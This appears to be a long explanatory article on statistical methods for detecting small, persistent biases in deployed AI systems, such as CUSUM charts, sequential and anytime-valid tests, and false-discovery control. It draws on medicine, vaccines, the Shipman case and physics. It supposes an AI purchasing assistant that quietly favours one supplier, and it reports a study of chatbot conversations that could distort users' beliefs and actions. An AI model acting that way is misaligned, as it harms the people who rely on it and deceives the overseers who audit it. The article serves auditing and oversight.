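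Four pilots in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States produced about 3.1 million records, 93% of them from one model in New York that predicts missed appointments. Another model warned of organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. For patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, it predicted an average risk of 0.18 when the latest blood test was under 2 hours old, but only 0.01 when the test was over 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign that doctors weren't worried. Its developers had looked for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect, but their analysis had excluded times when measurements were missing.

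An overall average can hide a large error in a small group. In the New York log, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss their evening appointments, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the predictions, so this 27-point gap shifts the overall average by about 0.02 points.

MedLog might not find the purchasing assistant's bias, since all the effects above are large. The log covers only cases in which AI played a part, so a comparison group must come from other records. The log also can't establish causes by itself. In Bern, doctors ordered a blood test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% at other times, but Noori and colleagues caution that a worsening patient could have prompted both the alarm and the test. To save storage, the protocol allows hospitals to keep detailed traces only for high-risk events. No balanced order would look risky, so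 an auditor would need a random sample. A random 2% of a million orders would be enough to detect a 1-point bias.

Another proposal would add an automatic assessment of each decision. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, suggests recording eight standard fields for each exchange between a professional and an AI system. They include whether the professional overrode the advice and a second language model's scores for how well the advice fits the evidence and the relevant policies. Tempest-Walters leaves the link to real outcomes to future work and acknowledges the circularity of using one opaque model to judge another. This is a serious problem for small biases because models often share errors, and a second model with the same bias toward supplier A would not flag it.

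Parikh and colleagues call for AI exposure registries modelled on drug-safety networks. They point out that AI exposure is harder to register than drug exposure for two reasons. First, one person's use can spill over to others, for example by changing a news feed they share. Second, a chatbot adapts to each user, so two people who use the same product for the same number of hours may have had quite different exposures. As of April 2026, they knew of no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health outcomes.

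### Miles and crashes

Self-driving cars come closest to having a complete record. Operators know how far their cars have driven, and US regulators require operators to report crashes. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with crash records for human drivers in the same places and on similar roads. The cars had two crashes with a suspected serious injury, 85% fewer than the roughly 13 expected at the human rate (95% interval 39% to 99%). Waymo's own figures to the end of 2025, which cover three times the mileage, show a reduction of around 90%.

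The data on human drivers are weaker than Waymo's because many minor crashes never reach the police, and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Waymo must report even small crashes. The company also chooses where its cars drive and did much of the analysis itself, although the crash reports are public. Even fairly large errors from these sources would not erase an effect of 85%.

An auditor would need about 19,600 injury crashes to detect that a software update had raised the injury crash rate by only 2%, even if the baseline rate were known perfectly. At one injury crash per million miles, collecting that many would take nearly 20 billion miles of driving.

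### Conversations without outcomes

Chatbot developers know their exposure almost as well as Waymo does, but they rarely learn what happened to the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for *disempowerment potential*, signs that a conversation might distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. Language models read and classified the conversations, so the researchers could work with rates and grouped summaries instead of reading users' chats.

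About 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Users tended to rate conversations with such potential more favourably than others, which suggests that complaints and ratings would be a poor way to find them. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from a selected group, conversations on which users had left feedback, and the study could not determine whether the models or their users had changed.

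These rates have a true denominator, which no incident database has. But they mostly describe the text of conversations, not what people later believed or did. In the purchasing example, this would be like knowing how often the assistant praised supplier A without knowing who got the order. There was also no comparison group of people who made similar decisions without Claude, and only Anthropic could have run the study. The rarest category is sensitive to classifier errors, since a false-positive rate of 0.017% would be enough to produce a figure of 1 in 6,000.

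### Cost, secrecy and missing outcomes

Labelling decisions can greatly increase statistical power. In the purchasing example, labels cut the number of purchases needed from nearly 200 million to 19,600.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. Sentinel's $220 million contract comes to about 34 cents per enrolled person per year, excluding what the partners had already spent on keeping records for billing and care. Logging AI use can also build on existing infrastructure. Noori and colleagues suggest placing the log where requests to a model already pass through a hospital's software, which requires no change to the model.

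Privacy is a harder problem, but the health networks show that an operator can count outcomes without holding the records. A total from a very small firm might still reveal a single order, so the operator would have to withhold small counts. Another drawback of local control is that outsiders can't inspect the raw data, and drug makers have been pressing the FDA for more access to Sentinel.

AI companies hold the data that outsiders need to scrutinise them, so Parikh and colleagues want laws that compel developers to share data and admit independent auditors. A more modest rule could require developers to publish how often each model version handles each kind of decision. These counts would provide denominators, which make even voluntary reports more informative. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government required vaccinators to record every dose, and the National Academies explain that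 this allowed officials to calculate reports per dose instead of relying on ratios between reports. By contrast, CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion piece from October 2026, criticises a government proposal to pay doctors for filing reports, which could raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not real injuries rise.

Missing outcomes are the most dangerous gap, because a larger log doesn't correct the bias they can cause. Suppose firms lose the records of 4% of B's orders and none of A's, perhaps because B sends its invoices on paper. An unbiased assistant would then appear to pick A 51% of the time, and a million orders would make the false result look certain. Logging twice as many orders makes up for losing half the outcomes only if they go missing at random. An auditor with a limited budget would do better to trace every outcome in a random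 sample of 20,000 orders than to collect a million incomplete records.

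## How soon can a small persistent shift be noticed?

An auditor who waits for a log of AI decisions to reach a million orders lets any harm continue in the meantime. Testing repeatedly as the data arrive could reveal the harm sooner, but an ordinary 5% test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if the auditor runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance.

Suppose the purchasing assistant handles 2,500 balanced orders a week, and every Monday the auditor applies the ordinary test to all orders so far. If the assistant is unbiased, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after the first Monday, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. The chance grows because A's running share fluctuates randomly, and each test is another opportunity for it to fall outside the test's limits. Testing each week's orders separately raises the chance of a false alarm within a year to 93%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues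 (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps repeating an ordinary test indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Clinical trials have the same problem, because researchers want to stop early if a drug works. In 1974 Klim McPherson restated the problem in terms of significance levels that doctors could understand, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*. Trials can allow for several looks at the data by setting a stricter threshold for each one. An auditor who may watch an assistant for years needs a method that works without a planned final look.

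### Adding up small excesses

At 2,500 orders a week, the 1-point bias gives A 25 extra orders, and the ordinary weekly noise is also 25 orders. The traditional factory control chart raises an alarm when one measurement lies more than three standard deviations from its baseline. It checks each week's figure separately, so ten slightly high weeks in a row don't trigger an alarm.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that carries the excess forward, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM:

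S = max(0, previous S + x − k), with an alarm when S rises above h

Here x is the week's surplus for A, measured in standard deviations, k is an allowance subtracted every week, and h is the alarm threshold. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. Without a bias, x averages zero, so S tends to lose half a unit a week and stays near its floor of zero. With the bias, x averages 1, so S gains half a unit a week and reaches 5 in about ten weeks. A second sum with the signs reversed is used to detect a bias toward B.

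An invented run shows the arithmetic:

| Week | Orders for A (1,250 expected) | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,265 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,290 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1,245 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1,280 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1,255 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1,305 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 1,270 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 1,295 | 1.8 | 5.7 (alarm) |

The three-standard-deviation chart would signal only if A had more than 1,325 orders in a week, and no week comes close. The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the start of the shift, because S was last zero just before week 1. If a new model version went live around then, the auditor can investigate that version first.

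JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes average waits for both charts. Applied to the assistant, they are:

| True bias | Three-standard-deviation chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (time between false alarms) | 370 weeks | 465 weeks |
| 0.25 points | 281 weeks | 139 weeks |
| 0.5 points | 155 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 0.75 points | 82 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 1 point | 44 weeks | 10 weeks |

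The CUSUM detects the 1-point bias about four times as fast as the older chart and raises fewer false alarms, one every nine years instead of one every seven. Both intervals assume that the auditor watches for a bias in either direction, and would roughly double if the auditor watched only for a bias toward A. The older chart is slightly faster for very large shifts. It takes 2 weeks on average to detect a shift of three standard deviations, while the CUSUM takes 2.6, so it makes sense to run both.

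The auditor should set k to half the shift worth finding. According to the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), this gives the shortest average detection delay among charts with the same interval between false alarms.

These waits depend on order volume. For an auditor with only 100 balanced orders a week, the bias would be 0.2 weekly standard deviations, and even a CUSUM tuned to a shift of that size would take about two years to detect it.

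They also depend on an accurate standard deviation. The figure of 25 orders assumes independent decisions. If every pair of orders in the same week had a correlation of 0.001, the true weekly standard deviation would be about 47 orders. An auditor who still used 25 would get a false alarm about every 17 weeks instead of every 465. It's safer to estimate the standard deviation from past weeks than to calculate it from theory.

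### Wald's test and its vaccine version

The rule about k comes from the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War to check arms production without testing more items than necessary. The test compares two exact hypotheses, such as a 50% share and a 51% share for A. After each order, the auditor divides the probability of that result under the 51% hypothesis by its probability under the 50% hypothesis, then multiplies a running total by this ratio. An order for A multiplies the total by 0.51/0.50 = 1.02, and an order for B by 0.49/0.50 = 0.98.

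The auditor stops when the likelihood ratio reaches one of two boundaries. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the auditor declares a bias at 0.80/0.05 = 16 and clears the assistant at 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. The test takes about 9,500 orders on average if the bias is real and 6,700 if there is none. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates, also looking only for a bias toward A, needs about 15,500 orders whether or not the bias is real.

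For weekly totals, the logarithm of Wald's ratio is close to x − 0.5, the amount the CUSUM adds each week. When the evidence favours an unbiased assistant, Wald's test eventually stops and accepts that there is no bias, while the CUSUM returns to zero and monitoring continues. The CUSUM is therefore better if an update could introduce a bias next month.

Wald's test is sensitive to the size of effect the auditor has in mind. If the true bias were half a point, a test designed for 1 point would clear the assistant about 64% of the time. Vaccine monitors, who rarely know in advance how much a vaccine might raise a risk, therefore often use a *maximised* version. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain how it works for counts of rare events. Instead of fixing the increase beforehand, the analyst uses whichever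 increase fits the data best. If c is the number of events observed so far and μ (mu) the number expected, the statistic is:

c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ) when c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise

The alarm threshold depends on how long monitoring may last. If monitoring ends when 20 events would be expected, the threshold for a 5% chance of any false alarm is 3.63. If 20 seizures have occurred when 10 were expected, the statistic is 20 × ln 2 − 10 = 3.86, which triggers the alarm. With 19 seizures it would be 3.20, and monitoring would continue. An analyst who looked only once, when 10 seizures were expected, could have raised an alarm at 16, so being able to look at any time requires four more seizures.

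With no minimum number of events, one seizure in the first days could trigger an alarm if fewer than 0.01 were expected. Requiring at least three events rules out such early alarms, which allows a lower threshold afterwards. Kulldorff and Silva show that when a vaccine doubles the risk, this requirement raises power from 92.1% to 93.6% and makes the average alarm come slightly sooner, when 6.6 events would be expected instead of 7.0. Smaller increases in risk still take much longer to detect. The power to detect a 50% increase is only 45% with a limit of 20 expected events, but 98% with a limit of 100.

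They argue that quick detection matters more in surveillance than in a clinical trial, where a short delay affects only the participants. A product under surveillance is already in general use, so every week of delay exposes more people. The same is true of an AI system after launch.

Leite (2018) found 31 near-real-time systems for monitoring vaccine safety, and this Poisson test was the most common method, at 44%. Only three quarters of the studies dealt with confounding (other differences that could explain an excess). The threshold corrects for repeated looks but not for a wrong baseline. If seizures were 10% more common than the analyst assumed, a harmless vaccine would probably trigger an alarm before monitoring reached 1,000 expected events. This helps explain why so many of the Datalink's signals were false.

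### Could anyone have caught Harold Shipman?

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered patients, most of them older women, over more than two decades. Police arrested him in September 1998. A public inquiry later identified 215 definite and 45 probable victims.

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a 2001 review of the case by Professor Richard Baker. He counted the death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in the practice, and compared them with the number expected from other local doctors. Among patients over 64, he found an excess of 175 women and 49 men, almost exactly the number of victims of that age that the inquiry confirmed a year later.

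Whether someone could have noticed in time depends on when the excess became distinguishable from chance. To look for a doubled death rate with Wald's test, an analyst adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for each death and subtracts 1 for each death expected. Thirty deaths where ten were expected would give a total of 10.8, above the 9.2 threshold for error rates of 1 in 10,000.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied Wald's test to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or only in 1997, about a year before his arrest, depending on the data source and whom they compared Shipman with. For older women, the 1985 alarm would have come after 40 deaths, according to Spiegelhalter (2019), in *Learning from Data*. Spiegelhalter and Best date that alarm to the end of the year, just before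 the 65th victim died, when at least 150 of the 215 confirmed victims were still alive.

Even the early date is theoretical, since nobody was collecting death rates for individual doctors. In the early 1990s Shipman had about 10 more deaths a year than expected, which Thomas equates to 1.7 standard deviations in *Could maths have caught Shipman?*. Even with those rates, a chart that required an excess of three standard deviations in a single year would have flagged a doctor with that many extra deaths only about one year in ten.

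The inquiry also wanted to know how many innocent doctors such monitoring would flag. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) applied CUSUM charts to 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. One threshold, set to detect an increase of two standard deviations, had an estimated 97% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate. Shipman and 32 other doctors crossed it. When the charts were set to detect a much larger increase, Shipman and 11 others crossed the threshold.

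England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors. If the five areas were typical, national monitoring would have flagged roughly 300 doctors besides Shipman at the stricter setting and 860 at the looser one. Thresholds need to be adjusted when thousands of doctors are monitored, and Aylin and colleagues had already made that adjustment.

Differences between doctors' patients were a bigger problem than chance. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, because some doctors looked after nursing homes or hospices and the data didn't record this. Aylin and colleagues widened the expected variation to allow for such differences, but could not account for all of them. In *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, Billett, Kendall and Old (2005) followed up five flagged doctors in West Sussex. They found no evidence of poor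 practice, and the high rates tracked deaths in nursing homes.

Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend the charts as a screening tool, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages. That seems right. False alarms should be easier to tolerate when they concern software, because they are quick to check and put no innocent person under suspicion of murder. After an alarm about the purchasing assistant, an auditor can spend a few hours running balanced cases with the suppliers' names swapped.

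Patients in England now register with a practice instead of an individual doctor, so one doctor's excess deaths are mixed with the normal results of several colleagues. An auditor has the same problem when a firm's records don't show which orders went through the assistant.

### Betting against an unbiased assistant

A newer family of tests lets the auditor check the data at any time and stop for any reason. These tests are easiest to understand as a form of gambling.

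The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each balanced order, bets 2% of their current wealth on supplier A at even odds. If the assistant is unbiased, these bets are fair, and no strategy can make a profit on average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because if more than 5% of auditors reached $20 and stopped there, the average wealth across all auditors would exceed $1. So an auditor who raises an alarm at $20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the betting lasts.

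Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid* and the wealth an *e-process*. The mathematical result behind the limit is Ville's inequality.

If the assistant picks A 51% of the time, wealth tends to grow by about 0.02% per order and reaches $20 after about 15,000 orders, or six weeks. Each bet multiplies wealth by 1.02 or 0.98, as in Wald's test, but the auditor doesn't have to stop at a lower boundary. The size of the stake affects the test's power, and above about 4%, losses outweigh gains and wealth shrinks despite the bias. A poorly chosen stake can't cause extra false alarms, though, so an auditor who doesn't know the size of the bias can adjust the stake as results come in.

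A long period without bias causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant is unbiased for a year and an update then introduces the 1-point bias. By then the bettor's wealth will typically have fallen to a few trillionths of a dollar, and recovering will take more than another year. A CUSUM avoids this by returning to zero. A bettor can avoid it by splitting the initial dollar into 100 equal parts and starting to bet with a new part each week. The part first bet at the time of the update then has to grow by a factor of 2,000, which takes about 15 weeks instead of 58.

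Zhou and colleagues use the same device for audits of AI systems.

### Bets on language models

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to check whether a model has changed since an earlier evaluation. The auditor sends the same prompts to the old and new versions, and a separate program scores each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, bets on how the two sets of scores will differ. The auditor doesn't need access to the models' internals.

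They tested this on three small open models, from Meta, Google and Mistral. They made ten altered versions of each model by removing its safety training to different degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the least altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. They also compared Llama 3's translations with those of a much better translation model, and the test detected the difference after 100 prompts in nearly every run.

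Almost any update changes a model slightly, so Richter and colleagues added a tolerance for changes too small to matter. In one case, they set it by measuring how much Llama 3's toxicity scores changed when they altered only the settings that control randomness in its answers. The tolerance is an estimate, and when it was close to the real difference between two models, two of the tests gave false alarms in 3 of 24 runs. That is more often than the intended 5%, though with so few runs it could have been chance.

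The method needs a reliable score for the behaviour being measured, and such a score may not exist for deception. It also isn't designed to find a bias that appears only after a rare trigger.

Zhou and colleagues address a different difficulty. Auditors often choose the next case after seeing the last result. Someone who finds two errors in medical notes about housing will naturally look at more of those notes. This is efficient, but it makes the results useless for estimating the system's average accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore test whether accuracy falls below a chosen minimum on any sizeable group of cases. A bet against a particular group remains fair however the auditor chose the group, as long as the choice came before the result.

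One test of the method used a language model that extracts social information from clinical notes. Human reviewers had checked 81 notes in 28 categories. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The required minimum was 83%. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to concentrate on the inaccurate ones, and it found the failure with fewer cases than auditors that followed a fixed plan.

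In a simulation with science questions, an auditor who already knew where the model was weak needed only 15 to 25 answers because the failures were large. If a model is right 58% of the time when 83% is required, a well-chosen bet reaches $20 after about 17 cases. The same calculation gives 15,000 cases for the purchasing assistant. Anytime-valid tests let auditors stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, but a small bias still takes many cases to detect.

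In the simulation, auditors with poor search strategies often passed models that had a real weakness. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating a pass as evidence that a system is safe everywhere unless the auditor was good at finding failures.

### When doctors act on the prediction

Medical algorithms are harder to monitor because doctors use the predictions to change the outcomes. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a complication without treatment. If doctors treat 50 of them and halve their risk, 30 patients will have the complication instead of 40, and the algorithm will appear to overestimate the risk.

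*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) considers monitoring only the untreated patients. Their overall error rate is misleading because doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated. The auditor should instead compare patients who received the same prediction. In the example, 20 of the 50 untreated patients would have the complication, which matches the predicted 40%.

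This works if doctors base their decisions on the prediction and other recorded information. If they also act on things that nobody records, they may treat the sicker half, and the rate among the untreated might be 30%. Feng and colleagues show that the auditor can still detect a change in the algorithm if this 10-point gap stays constant. The gap might shift, since doctors who come to trust an algorithm may change whom they treat.

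High trust also slows detection. If doctors treated 95 of the 100 patients, only 5 would be left to monitor, and the auditor would need ten times as long to collect the same number of outcomes as when 50 went untreated.

Feng and colleagues developed a CUSUM chart for this setting, with alarm limits that adjust as the mix of patients changes. They tried it on an algorithm that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the algorithm unchanged, but the algorithm's predictions stayed accurate when they kept retraining it on new data.

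Supplier B could cause a similar effect in the purchasing example. If B responds to lost orders by cutting prices, some of the orders that used to be balanced will go to B on merit. An auditor who kept using the old prices to decide which orders were balanced would see A's share of those orders fall back toward 50%, even though the assistant was as biased as before.

### Shifts that cause no alarm

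Tests for a shift can miss a bias that has been present since the first day. If the auditor takes the assistant's first few months as the baseline, that baseline will be 51%, and a CUSUM will not signal as long as the assistant keeps picking A 51% of the time. Richter and colleagues' test would also miss the bias if the old and new models shared it. The auditor needs a baseline from outside the system, such as the 50% that applies by definition to balanced orders, or purchases from before the launch.

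Estimating the baseline from a short period also causes errors. With 16 weeks of data, the estimate has a standard error of 0.25 points. If it is 0.25 points too low, the CUSUM will raise a false alarm for a bias toward A every 139 weeks on average.

A moving baseline, set to the average of the past 52 weeks, can completely hide a slow change. In the earlier example of an assistant that spreads over five years, A's share rises by 0.2 points a year. Each week would be only about 0.1 points above the average of the previous 52, far below the allowance of 0.5 that the CUSUM subtracts. After five years A would have gained a full point, probably without an alarm. An auditor who updates the baseline to follow seasons and prices should therefore keep a second chart with the original baseline.

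Late data can hide a real shift or cause a false alarm. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that auditors should monitor AI systems continuously after launch, but note that the true outcomes may arrive late or never. Leite studied whether British medical records could support rapid vaccine monitoring and also named delays as a possible obstacle.

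If the 4% of B's invoices missing in the earlier example were only a month late, the CUSUM would still raise an alarm after about ten weeks, even though the completed records would show no bias.

Correcting old figures as invoices arrive only partly solves this. The 5% limit on false alarms requires the auditor to place each bet before seeing the result and to settle it once. An auditor who revises last month's results settles old bets again, after choosing later stakes based on the first version. Leaving each week out until its invoices are complete would keep the limit intact but delay every alarm by about a month.

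## How many false alarms come from watching thousands of outcomes?

A CUSUM chart or a betting test tracks one outcome, such as supplier A's share of balanced orders. A real auditor would not know in advance to watch A. The assistant might favor any supplier, or affect prices, delivery times or defects, so the auditor would have to monitor all of these.

Suppose the auditor monitors 2,000 outcomes and the assistant affects 20 of them. If every test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the auditor can expect 16 true alarms (80% of 20) and 99 false ones (5% of 1,980). About 86% of the alarms would then be false, even though each test works as designed.

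The 5% is the share of unaffected outcomes that raise an alarm. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare real effects are. If the assistant affected 200 outcomes instead of 20, there would be 160 true alarms and 90 false ones, so only 36% of the alarms would be false.

### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for each of the 2,000 outcomes is then 0.0025%, and the chance of one or more false alarms is at most 5%, no matter how the outcomes are related.

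Raising the alarm line from 1.96 to 4.22 standard errors lowers power. For 80% power, the bias now has to equal 5.06 standard errors instead of 2.80. That takes 3.3 times as much data, or about 64,000 decisions per outcome for a 1-point bias instead of 19,600. An auditor who can't get more data will find only one or two of the 20 effects. The amount of data needed grows slowly as more outcomes are added, though. Monitoring 200,000 outcomes would take about 90,000 decisions each.

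*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) argues that researchers often don't need to avoid every false alarm. Someone who screens chemicals for possible new drugs can tolerate some false leads, as long as they don't overwhelm the next stage of testing. The paper therefore proposes limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false.

Their procedure uses *p-values*. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. To keep the false discovery rate at 5%, the analyst:

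1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. gives each one a limit, equal to its rank times 5% divided by the number of tests;
3. finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit;
4. raises an alarm for that result and every result above it.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied this to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients, which had compared 15 kinds of cardiac and other events:

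| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | No |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | No |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 | No |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 | No |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 | No |
| 10–15 | 0.3240 or more | 0.0333–0.0500 | No |

Nine results are significant at the 5% level without correction, three with the Bonferroni correction, and four with the new procedure. The result that passes the new procedure but not Bonferroni is a reduction in deaths, which the trial's investigators had reported without any correction.

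If none of the treatments' effects differed, 15 tests would produce, on average, about 0.14 p-values of 0.0095 or less. The trial produced four, so chance could account for about 4% of them. Including the fifth-smallest p-value would raise this figure to 6%, which is over the limit.

For the 2,000 outcomes, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | True alarms (of 20) | False alarms | Decisions per outcome for 80% power |
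|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 99 | 19,600 |
| False discovery rate of 50% | 10 | 10 | 31,000 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 43,000 |
| Bonferroni | 1.6 | 0.05 | 64,000 |

The alarm counts assume 19,600 decisions per outcome and independent tests. The procedure also works when outcomes tend to rise and fall together, but to cover every possible kind of dependence among 2,000 tests, the analyst has to divide the limits by about 8. Even then, the guarantee applies to an average, so there could be no false alarms for eleven months and dozens in the twelfth, when a market shock moves many outcomes at once.

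Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure needs all the p-values at once, but an auditor who tests each new model version as it comes out never has the full list. Online versions of the procedure handle p-values one at a time. As *PAPRIKA* (2020) describes it, the analyst starts with an allowance for error, each test uses some of it, and each discovery adds to it.

In a simple version of one such rule, LORD, the auditor starts with an allowance of 2.5% and uses half of what remains as the threshold for each test. The first four thresholds are 1.25%, 0.63%, 0.31% and 0.16%. If the third test raises an alarm, the auditor receives another 2.5%, and the fourth threshold rises to 1.4%. Practical versions use up the allowance more slowly, but after a long period without alarms the thresholds still become too strict to detect a small bias.

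A refinement called SAFFRON estimates how much of the budget was used on tests with no real effect. According to *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018), it can make more discoveries than LORD when real effects are common and strong. Small AI biases are probably neither common nor strong. The usual proofs for both rules assume independent p-values, but *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends them to tests that are positively related to their neighbours in the sequence.

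### The particle that wasn't there

Particle physicists have the same problem when they look for a new particle of unknown mass. The particle would show up as a bump in a graph, but random noise also produces bumps, and is more likely to produce one somewhere when the search is wide. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, explain that physicists must therefore ask how likely noise is to produce such a bump anywhere in the range. The answer gives the bump's *global significance*, while its *local significance* measures how unlikely the bump is at the one place where it appeared.

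In December 2015, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, ATLAS and CMS, reported more pairs of photons than expected at a mass of about 750 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), six times the mass of the Higgs boson. The figures below come from the ATLAS Collaboration's *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016) and the CMS Collaboration's *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016), with significance in standard deviations:

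| Experiment | Local significance | Chance at that place | Global significance | Chance anywhere in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.9 | 1 in 21,000 | 2.1 | 1 in 56 |
| CMS | 3.4 | 1 in 3,000 | 1.6 | 1 in 18 |

The ATLAS team calculated the global figure by simulating many experiments with no new particle and recording the largest bump in each, whatever its mass or width, according to *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016).

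Physicists wrote some 500 papers to explain the bump (Commissariat, *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump*, 2016). By August 2016, each experiment had collected almost four times as much new data, and neither found an excess at 750 GeV. Some bump is always the largest, and in the new CMS data it was at 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 standard deviations and a global significance below 1 (CMS Collaboration, *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, 2016).

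The excitement was understandable because two separate detectors had found an excess at nearly the same mass. But each global figure covers only one search, and the experiments run hundreds. A few hundred searches should produce several 1-in-56 results by chance.

In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) trace physicists' five-standard-deviation threshold for a discovery to the false alarms that come from looking in many places. In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps in its data a year, enough for several to reach four standard deviations by chance. A colleague had written a program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones. The first physicist to try it picked out two simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

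An auditor can adapt the ATLAS method by shuffling the labels that show which firms use the assistant, rerunning all 2,000 tests and recording the strongest result. After 1,000 shuffles, a result from the real data is significant at the 5% level across all 2,000 tests if it is stronger than 950 of the recorded results. Shuffling keeps each firm's records together, so the method accounts for correlations between outcomes, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. The method is valid only if firms with and without the assistant would otherwise be interchangeable.

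Grosso and colleagues stress that interpreting a global figure requires knowing what counted as "elsewhere". An auditor who watches 2,000 outcomes should therefore judge the same alarm differently from a regulator who receives reports from 500 such auditors.

### Searching a tree

Treating 2,000 outcomes as separate wastes information when many are related. A vaccine that causes convulsions might produce a few extra cases under each of several diagnostic codes, but too few under any one code to raise an alarm. *Tree-based scan statistics* test the codes both individually and in groups. The Sentinel Initiative gives the example of grouping seizures caused by fever with similar diagnoses under the broader heading of convulsions.

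The analyst arranges the diagnoses in a tree, from specific conditions to broad categories, and calculates how far the number of cases on each branch exceeds the expected number. The test statistic is the strongest excess on any branch. As in the ATLAS search, the analyst then simulates many datasets with no effect and finds the strongest excess in each, so the false-alarm rate is the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the tree.

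Martin Kulldorff introduced the tree-based scan statistic in 2003 to study deaths from occupational disease. In *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found 44 studies that use or develop it. In one of these, *Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics*, the Vaccine Safety Datalink searched more than 60,000 possible adverse events after a COVID-19 booster.

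For AI outcomes, the tree could divide decisions by sector, then by task, then by model version. Suppose there are four sectors, four tasks in each and four versions for each task, with 2,500 balanced orders for every combination. This makes 85 branches, counting the whole tree and every level below it. If the assistant has a 1-point bias throughout office supplies and no bias elsewhere, the expected results along one path are:

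| Branch | Balanced orders | Expected surplus for A | Surplus divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All purchasing | 160,000 | 400 | 2 |
| Office supplies (sector) | 40,000 | 400 | 4 |
| Reordering paper (task) | 10,000 | 100 | 2 |
| Reordering paper with version 4 | 2,500 | 25 | 1 |

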